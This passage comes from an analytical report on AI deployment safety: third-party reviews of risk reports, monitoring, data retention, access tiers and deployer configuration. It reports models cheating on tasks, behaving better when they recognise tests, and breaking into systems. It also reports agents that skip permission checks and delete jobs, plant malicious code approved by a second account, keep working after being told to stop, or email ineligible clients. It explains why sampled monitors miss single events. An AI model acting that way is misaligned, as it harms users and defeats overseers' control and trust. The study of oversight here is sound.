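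METR's main doubt is about the alignment tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR expects that models can recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. On its own tasks, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it did not check both models in the same way. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals.

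METR found no significant problem with Anthropic's reasoning about other AI developers, but it did find one with the reasoning about governments, because that argument relies heavily on the alignment tests, which provide the only factor Anthropic rates as strong for governments. If the tests deserve less weight, the argument depends more on governments using the model cautiously and on officials noticing when something is wrong.

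METR also wanted Anthropic to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since that developer might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic (2025) had included such a condition in its pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, according to METR, but the 2026 report left it out. The omission matters because Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, and readers of the 2026 report could not tell how much of that use would be too much.

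In its February review, METR also objected to how Anthropic had treated the risk that whatever made one copy of a model misbehave could spread to others, for example through messages or code. Anthropic argued that a person would probably notice before hundreds of copies were affected. METR accepted this for use inside Anthropic but not outside, and thought Anthropic had "assumed away" the possibility that a problem might spread among outside users and then reach the company. METR rated the issue minor and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report.

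METR saw the unredacted report and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but none of the evidence METR lists describes how customers supervise the model. METR also says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic also treats a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety, and METR's argument has the same weakness.

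### The Risk Reports of 2026

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats much of the sabotage argument and covers three other risks, two from chemical and biological weapons and one from AI that speeds up research. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument resembles the misuse case for the imaginary developer, and Anthropic runs all of the controls itself. It screens requests to Opus 4.6 with classifiers, pays people to find ways past them, looks for widely available jailbreaks and protects the model's parameters from theft. Sonnet 4, which knows noticeably less about biology and chemistry, has lighter protection.

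Anthropic lets some customers use the model without the classifiers, and it vets each one. Like the partners that use Mythos 5, these customers have to keep other people from using their access.

Anthropic published a separate update in April on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to certain customers. According to *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, the Mythos update is the only company risk report that explicitly discusses how misalignment might spread while a model is in use. Redwood expects this risk to grow, partly because companies may let AI systems keep more memory between tasks.

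The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, with a separate sub-claim for outside use. The sub-claim is that outside use is less likely than use inside the company to cause catastrophic harm, and that such harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic describes most threats from inside use as "likely to be mitigated". The report has about six pages on the main group of inside threats and about one on outside use.

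For use inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would have to make several attempts, that some of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that Anthropic would then fix the problem. For outside use, it argues instead that the models are used less and more cautiously. This comparison makes sense only for important settings, such as other AI developers and governments, because the public as a whole uses the models far more than Anthropic's staff do. Even in those settings, Anthropic does not control how cautious deployers are.

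Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi is also sceptical of the safety argument about internal use. Anthropic relies on noticing at least one attempt, but it noticed the first three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If a developer can miss break-ins in transcripts it holds, it has less reason to expect customers to catch them.

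Anthropic has since acted on both internal and outside use. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding monitoring to most use of frontier agents inside the company. It also sets out best practices for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Those organisations now know more about what Anthropic needs from them, but they are a small and specialised group of deployers.

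The August report also disclosed a failure that no customer caused. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that exchanges with the company's contractors went unscreened for eleven months. Developers still have to check the controls they run themselves, even though those are easier for them to check.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's own text, so they had no separate evidence about how outside deployers behave.

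### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to scheme. The argument's outside reviewers found that it also depends on ordinary oversight, which Google DeepMind neither describes nor shows to be effective. The safety case covers only use inside the company, so it makes no claim about use by customers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that these companies use themselves. The exercise is valuable because an outsider compared several developers. But like Google DeepMind's case, it covers only the companies' own use, so it cannot support a claim that OpenAI's models are safe when used by a customer with weaker oversight.

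### The conditions compared

None of the conditions below clearly qualifies for the top grade, which requires a developer both to state a condition and to show that it holds. The conditions on user reports and on customers exempt from classifiers come closest, because Anthropic describes what it does to make them more likely to hold.

| Argument | What carries most of the weight | What it needs from deployers | Grade |
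|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6: training is unlikely to produce harmful goals | Experience with earlier models, and training methods | Users and researchers notice serious misbehaviour and report it | Stated, with some evidence |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6: sabotage at other AI developers | Alignment tests and the other developer's own staff | Staff notice suspicious reasoning or actions | Stated without evidence |
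| The same argument | The same | No other major developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards | Unstated, though Anthropic stated it in 2025 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6: sabotage in governments | Alignment tests and limited use by governments | No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Stated without evidence |
| Anthropic, February: known chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers and other developer-run controls | Customers exempt from the classifiers keep other people out | Partly stated, with vetting as support |
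| Anthropic, August: harm from outside use | Less outside use in important settings, and more caution there | Deployers remain more cautious than Anthropic's own staff | Stated, with a brief argument |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro: inability to scheme | The model's lack of ability | Ordinary oversight prevents severe harm | Stated without evidence |
| The same argument | The same | Particular teams use the model under particular oversight | Unstated |

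### What the scores for safety frameworks measure

A developer's safety framework is a general policy for all its models, and the arguments above are supposed to put such policies into practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that gave one developer only half marks because it left its assumptions unstated, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, and none scored above 50% on deployment measures.

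The study judged what each company had written about its deployment measures, which are the safeguards a developer promises to apply once people are using a model. A framework scores well if it defines these measures precisely for each level of danger and shows that they would be enough. A company would score badly if its framework was vague, even if its safeguards were excellent, and could score well on promises it did not keep. The result therefore does not mean that half of all deployments are unsafe, or that half of all customers ignore the rules.

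The scores are therefore evidence about the published arguments, and only indirectly about safety. They fit the pattern in the table, where developers often name a condition but seldom show that it holds. The scores predate all the Risk Reports of 2026, so some companies may explain their safeguards better now.

### Whether developers assume careful deployers without saying so

Anthropic has a good answer to much of the criticism that safety arguments assume careful deployers without saying so. If Opus 4.6 has no harmful goals, a customer who never checks its work adds little risk of sabotage. If classifiers on Anthropic's servers stop requests for help with weapons, they stop them for careless customers too. The sabotage argument also concerns a few powerful organisations, so it depends little on whether a furniture shop supervises its coding agent.

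Developers sometimes openly acknowledge that they assume outside deployers will be careful. Anthropic says that it does not monitor outside users for sabotage, that privacy limits its enforcement, and that it knows little about government use. METR knew about these limits and still agreed with the overall rating.

The charge is stronger where the different parts of the argument have to make up for one another. In the August report, as thezvi explains, Anthropic treats each kind of risk as a product of three factors:

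R = P × H × M

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and M is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The blogger calls the formula true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure its factors, but it still helps show what the claim about outside use requires.

As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's controls fail to prevent a tenth of the harm inside the company, while weaker oversight outside fails to prevent half. If P × H is 1 inside, the inside risk is 0.1. Outside deployers give the model less power, so let P × H be 0.1 there. The outside risk is then 0.05, half the inside risk, and Anthropic's ranking is correct. If the outside deployers come to trust the model and give it three times as much power to do harm, the outside risk rises to 0.15 and exceeds the inside risk, even though the model and Anthropic's controls have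 not changed.

In this argument, weak oversight by outside deployers is acceptable only as long as they are also slow to hand power to AI. Anthropic has a condition that triggers reconsideration if a government is no longer slow to do so. It dropped the equivalent condition for other AI developers, and in either case it would probably have to learn of the change from someone else.

The published arguments also leave out most of the harm an ordinary customer could suffer through its own carelessness. The August report does not count sloppy code or honest mistakes as misalignment, as thezvi points out, and its threshold is catastrophic harm. If an agent misread an instruction and deleted a company's customer records, that would not count against the "low" rating. Anthropic never argued that the rating justifies a business checking the agent's work less often.

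## Monitoring: who can see how a model is used

Most published arguments depend on somebody noticing when something goes wrong. Monitoring means recording what people ask a model and what the model does, and checking the records for signs of harm. It involves three jobs: spotting users who misuse the model, spotting harmful actions the model takes that nobody asked for, and learning about incidents afterwards so that someone can fix the cause. A company may do one job well and another badly, because each job needs different data.

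### What each job needs

Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent at work. If a thief copies the programmer's API key and uses it to attack other companies, a monitor has to compare requests over several days to recognize that they no longer come from the programmer. If instead the agent deletes a database to get rid of an error message, the programmer's requests will look harmless. The monitor needs to see the agent's commands and know that the agent wasn't supposed to touch that database. If nobody notices the data is gone until a client complains three months later, an investigator needs records from three months earlier.

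| Job | Data it needs | Who usually has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Spot misuse by a user | Requests and answers, linked across sessions and accounts, and some knowledge of who the user is | Developer or cloud provider, for the text; deployer, for the user's identity and purpose |
| Spot harmful actions by the model | The model's instructions, reasoning and commands, and what it had permission to do | Developer, for text that reaches its servers; deployer, for permissions and for effects on its own systems |
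| Learn of incidents afterwards | Stored records, or a report from someone who saw the harm | Whoever kept the records; the people affected |

### What a developer can see on its own servers

A developer sees the requests and answers that its classifiers screen. It also sees the results of an agent's commands, because the agent must send them back to the model to get its next step. The developer can therefore follow much of what an agent does on someone else's computer.

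The text of a request often doesn't show why the customer wants an answer. A security engineer and an intruder might ask the same question about a flaw in a company's software. The engineer's employer could easily tell them apart because it knows whom it hired to test the software, but the AI developer may see only two similar requests.

Some harm also becomes visible only across many requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be innocent on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of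 slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. Attackers can also divide the work among agents. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The developer has to keep old requests to see such patterns. Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes requests and answers once it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer can't compare it with earlier ones.

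Monitoring gets more complicated when customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform, any conversations the service stores stay with Amazon or Google.

### The 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, including the newest, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added in November. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention and wanted to use the new models.

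By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, the systems flag it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The best evidence for the rule comes from attacks on customers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of Anthropic's report, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or API key against the customer that owned it. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. These cases show that checking requests one at a time is not enough, but they don't give a detection rate, because Anthropic can't count the attacks it missed.

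Keeping records for 30 days is long enough to catch many attacks in progress, but short for an investigation. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, in test transcripts that a strict 30-day limit would have erased months earlier. Similarly, if a novice needed 75 days to get past the safeguards and finish the work, the developer would never have records of more than 40% of the attempt at once, unless an early request triggered a flag.

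### Privacy objections and the move to customers' own storage

Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that they may not be allowed to share with another company. A court could also order a developer to hand over anything on its servers, or a hacker could steal it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The article also objects that Anthropic decides for itself what to flag and can keep flagged content for up to two years.

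In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across requests that OpenAI's staff cannot read.

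Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers to design its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It opened a public beta on November 23 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What looks for misuse | Who can read a flagged conversation |
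|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, for customers who buy directly from Anthropic | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's automated systems | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Temporary zero retention | Nowhere, unless the customer keeps a copy | Anthropic's classifiers, one request at a time | The customer, if it kept a copy |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud storage | Anthropic's automated systems; on Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud provider runs them | The customer's security team |
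| Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys | OpenAI's automated systems | The customer; OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity |

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes part of a developer-run control depend on the deployer. Software still detects suspicious activity, but the customer's staff decide whether each alert is real. (Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case", but the term here doesn't mean an argument that a system is safe.) Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own staff to review the alerts because those staff are already cleared to see the material.

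The change could well be an improvement when keys are stolen. A bank knows which of its staff use Claude and what for, and as the likely victim it has a strong reason to investigate. The arrangement is weaker when the customer is careless, or when the person misusing the model is someone the security team reports to. Abdullahi writes that the team reports back to Anthropic after reviewing a flag, so what Anthropic learns depends partly on how well the team investigates and how candid it is. OpenAI would depend a little less on its customers, because it plans to use the type of activity to decide whether it needs to enforce its rules.

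Outsiders can't yet judge how well either system detects misuse. When DeepLearning.AI published its comparison, neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read data that its staff can't see. A safety case that relied on either system would need measurements of how many attacks it catches and how often customers act on the alerts.

The temporary option has a more obvious weakness. Anthropic can again check these customers' requests only one at a time, and it introduced retention because some attacks escape that kind of check. Anthropic chooses which customers are eligible and can withdraw the option, so the added risk may be small if it chooses well. But the safety argument then depends on that choice and on the customers keeping their keys safe.

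### The contractor gap

The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026 without the blocking classifiers for biological weapons. They worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk with models and rate the answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out a person with harmful intentions. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one.

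The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic's reviewers therefore saw no alerts, just as they would have if the classifiers had been running and nobody had misused the models.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because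 most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the review has two weak points. The Next Web mentions no check of the conversations that Sonnet 5 had passed as harmless, so the result depends on how rarely Sonnet 5 misses something. Anthropic also argues, in defending the 30-day rule, that some misuse is visible only across many requests. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a patient person could have spread a project over many short conversations, and a search for harmful content in individual messages might not have connected them.

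The gap ended in April 2026. Anthropic has since corrected the rating for known chemical and biological weapons in its February report from "very low" to "low", because the report had not considered the feedback platforms. It also said that the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely, and it hopes other developers will check their own systems for the same fault.

An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, and used models that were not part of their work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. The episode suggests that Anthropic's slowest step was noticing the problem, and the one-month deadline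 in the worked safety case does not count the time that takes.

### What models do on other people's systems

The measures so far are mostly for detecting people who misuse a model. Anthropic relied on outside users and researchers to report harmful actions by Opus 4.6 itself. It admits it has put only modest effort into testing how reliably people report bad behaviour, and it isn't confident that even its own staff would report every important kind of problem.

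Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly fills this gap. According to Pogorelec, the system can also flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database. OpenAI gives a similar example for its own system, an agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop. Software that reads only text could catch both. An agent is harder to catch when it does something that looks normal to an outsider, such as deleting files that only the customer knows are important.

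An evaluation by the AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows how much can depend on the deployer. According to the blog's analysis of the August report, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards, and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to approve it. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it wrote about the incident. The institute is a specialist and was studying this behaviour, but an ordinary business might not have kept the transcripts or known what to look for.

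Government use is even harder to observe. Anthropic explains that its limited view also weakens its testing before release, because it can't easily build realistic tests for settings it doesn't know. It worries in particular about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in the model and that appear only in certain circumstances.

After a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to a June article in The Next Web. His answer suggests that Anthropic could not check this itself and would have to learn it from the military, though it is not evidence that Claude contributed to the strike. A safety case for military use would need an agreement on who keeps records of the model's use and when the developer hears about an incident.

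### How closely deployers watch

Anthropic deploys its own models, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives unusually detailed figures on how the company monitors them. One monitor checks all the reasoning and answers from common agent tools. Another, which also receives the instructions, checks 25% of the important actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

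A low sampling rate can detect a habit but will usually miss a single event. If the monitor picks each request independently with probability q, the chance that it picks at least one of n requests is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 0.2% of requests are sampled, an agent that makes 100 requests during a break-in has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. The chance reaches 50% at about 350 requests. The monitor must still recognise a sampled request as part of a break-in.

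Sampling every request would create a different problem, because someone has to deal with the alerts. At the time of the Opus 4.6 report, one of Anthropic's monitors raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read around 20 transcripts. In one test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of sabotage.

An invented example shows why a good monitor still produces so many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 91% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 10,000 alerts a week, and only about nine will be real. Someone who read 20 random alerts each week would find a real one in fewer than 2% of weeks. A customer that receives alerts from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate,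 which Anthropic's announcement does not give.

Gaps in monitoring coverage can matter more than the quality of the monitor. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff who use sensitive computers.

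There is much less evidence about other deployers. Anthropic reports that large companies have long monitored their staff for insider threats and now want help doing the same for agents. The companies it consulted include the largest US banks and a quarter of the Fortune 100. They are probably among the most careful deployers, and they were helping to design a product they wanted to use, so their interest is weak evidence about a typical business. The Singapore AI Safety Institute remarks more broadly that some deployers lack effective safety measures, but this is too general to show how common logging is.

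For a survey of companies' AI logging to support a safety case, researchers would have to ask what share of agent activity the logs cover, how long the company keeps them, and how many alerts a person investigated in the past month. Asking only whether a company logs its use of AI would not be enough, because it could truthfully answer yes even if its logs left out agents that staff had set up for themselves, or if nobody ever opened the logs. An auditor could get better evidence by planting a harmless imitation of an attack and timing how long the company takes to notice.

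## Access limits and settings: what the deployer must configure

Access limits can prevent harm that monitoring would catch only after it had begun. Some limits restrict who may use the model, and others restrict what the model may reach. A bank might let only its fraud team use an AI agent, and let the agent read payment records but not move money. A developer can do a lot to control who uses a model on its servers, but much less to control what the model reaches on a customer's systems, because only the customer knows which files are sensitive and which tools the job requires.

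### Who may use a model

An identity check links an account to a person or an organisation. A developer might ask for a company's registration details or a person's identity document before it issues an API key. After that, the developer can see which key a request carries but has to trust the customer about who sent it.

In a tiered release, a developer gives different groups versions of a model with different safeguards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and also planned a third tier for biologists.

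| Tier, as of June 2026 | Who may use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | Extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Planned biology programme | A small number of life science researchers | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, cybersecurity safeguards kept |

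When one of Fable 5's extra classifiers detects a restricted topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. Specialists have another way to get the full model, so Anthropic can set strict classifiers for everyone else. Lifting only the safeguards that block a group's work also limits the damage if access leaks, since an intruder who took over a biologist's account would still face the cybersecurity classifiers.

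Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic vets its partner organisations, but each one decides which of its staff get access, where it stores its API key and how quickly it removes access for people who leave. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers without finding one, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The launch announcement describes no comparable test of how well partners guard their access.

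An identity check may also miss facts that matter later, such as users' nationality, which Anthropic could not verify when the US export controls took effect in June 2026. An employer usually knows its staff's nationalities, but it may not know which of them can reach a given model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that businesses list every direct and indirect integration that could call a frontier model, including coding tools and automated workflows, and check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, which did not depend on customers doing any of this but also cut off users whom the export controls did not cover.

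Developers can sometimes replace a customer's promise with a control of their own. For example, Anthropic no longer relies only on its terms of service to stop customers from using Claude to build competing models. Fable 5 also has a classifier that detects work on frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models. Anthropic argues that this avoids helping the developers who are most willing to break the rule. The method works only for activities that a classifier can detect from the text, so Anthropic could not use it to check whether a customer's agent has permission to open a particular folder.

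### Safeguards that belong to the developer's app

A company that builds on a model through an API may not get all the protections in the developer's own app. In Anthropic's apps, for example, the fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is automatic and the user is notified. Through the main API, Fable 5 blocks the request by default and gives a reason, and the customer has to set up any fallback itself. Leaving the fallback out makes the product less convenient but no more dangerous.

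Other safeguards are missing unless the customer adds them. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its own app. A system prompt is the written instructions a model receives at the start of each conversation. A company that offers a companion chatbot through the API writes its own, so it would have to know about the problem and write similar instructions, or wait for Anthropic to fix it in a later model.

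The same issue arose before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven AI products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR, says that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

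Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the nonprofit's test used the developer interface (API), according to the NPR story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If Anthropic is right, a newspaper that built a voter guide on the API could have given readers worse answers than Claude's web interface unless it added its own safeguards. If the nonprofit is right, the web interface's safeguards did little for accuracy, and even a careful newspaper could not have fixed the problem by copying them. Testers could settle this by asking both versions the same questions on the same days and publishing separate error rates.

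Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources and that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. That figure covers Anthropic's own app, so it doesn't show how many voters used products that other companies had built on Claude, or what information those products gave them.

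### What a model may reach

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to answer clients' questions about their claims. The insurer can limit what the agent can do in three main ways. Tool permissions determine which tools the agent has and how it may use them, so the agent might be able to read a claim but not approve a payment. Isolation separates the agent from other systems, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection. Written instructions describe the agent's job and what it must not do, such as promise a client that a claim will succeed.

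If set up correctly, permissions and isolation still work when the model tries to do something it shouldn't. Instructions work only if the model follows them, but they can cover matters that software can't easily check.

Excessive permissions are easy to overlook because the agent still does its job. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026), a security tester describes finding a misconfigured Microsoft Copilot assistant that revealed every employee's salary.

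Permissions also determine how much an attacker gains by taking over an approved tool. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to a November report by the technology site Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

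The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI made such an attack possible, but it shows why a company can't rely only on controlling who uses a tool. Anyone who hijacks an approved tool can use the access the company gave it, so the company's protection then depends on how narrow that access is.

### A small firm with and without written constraints

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on settings. Its experiment uses a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, an outside compliance consultant for two days a month and no security team. The firm's agent can search 415 contact records, look up portfolios, open documents and send emails, which the simulation logs but never delivers. A manager asks the agent to send clients their quarterly performance updates. Only current clients who count as professional investors and have consented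 to marketing may receive them, and in the main comparison only 14 contacts qualify.

Voroshilov gave the agent one of two system prompts. One stated the task and its three constraints in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, the manager complained, up to six times, that there were too few recipients. No message gave permission to break a rule or named a group for the agent to add. If the agent asked a question, it got a reply such as "Use your judgement".

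| Constraints in the system prompt | Messages from the manager | Runs with a search that dropped a constraint | Runs that contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written down | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Written down | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Not written down | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

With six messages, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the constraints were written down and in 13 of 15 when they were not. If writing them down made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 400 such experiments. In the runs with breaches, the agent emailed either 14 or 31 people with written constraints and up to 220 without them.

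The abstract is misleading on two points. It describes an agent that refused six requests and broke the rules in two of fifteen runs, but two of fifteen is the result for three messages. It also states that 94% of the 220 recipients in the largest run had no demonstrable consent to marketing. The correct figure is 60% (131 recipients), while 94% (206 recipients) is the share who were ineligible for any reason. The corrected figures still support the main finding.

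Even with written constraints, in every run the agent made at least one search that left out a constraint, though it usually decided not to email the extra people. A test that counted only sent emails would have missed how often it came close to emailing them. The emails had correct returns and a suitable closing. A compliance officer who read them one by one would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in who received them.

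Voroshilov then added four controls to the setup that had no written constraints. They repeated the authorised purpose at every turn, limited what the search tool could return, kept a log, and checked each email before it went out. With all four, the agent contacted no ineligible people in any of 15 runs and emailed all 14 eligible clients in 13 of them.

Without the search limit, the agent still searched too widely in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email an ineligible person. With only the log and the email check, it tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. Those runs took about twice as many steps, and two of them reached no recipients. The email check prevented the harm, but the agent needed the stated purpose to do its job well.

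Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, but the results support this only for the email check. The experiment did not test the search limit alone, a log can't stop anything, and the system prompt constraints failed in 4 of 15 runs. Repeating the purpose at every turn may work better than stating it once, though with so few runs the difference could be chance.

Which rule the agent broke depended on the firm's records. In one version of the data, it ignored the investor classification but respected consent, and in another it ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov goes too far in inferring that a rule's legal seriousness played no part, because in the first version the agent respected consent even though ignoring it would have produced more recipients (140 instead of 94). Still, the same agent with the same instructions can break different rules at different firms,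 so a developer can't find every failure by testing the model on the developer's own data.

Settings also can't compensate for bad records. In ten runs without pressure, the agent searched correctly, but about a tenth of its recipients had duplicate records that contradicted each other, so the firm could not have proved they were eligible.

The experiment has serious limits. Voroshilov, the sole author, designed the controls, judged the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The firm and its manager are invented. Nearly all runs used one DeepSeek model. Two runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o failed in the same way, but Voroshilov did not test the controls on a second model, and newer models might behave better. Fifteen runs also leave the rates uncertain, since 4 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%.

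Voroshilov asserts that small firms usually leave such constraints unwritten, but doesn't measure how many do. The experiment is still good evidence that one sentence in a system prompt can matter a great deal. A developer that tests its model with a precise description of the task can't assume the same results for a customer that describes the task vaguely.

### Safeguards that people recommend but do not use

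Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security specialists at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models and worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. One might expect such specialists to configure AI tools more carefully than most people.

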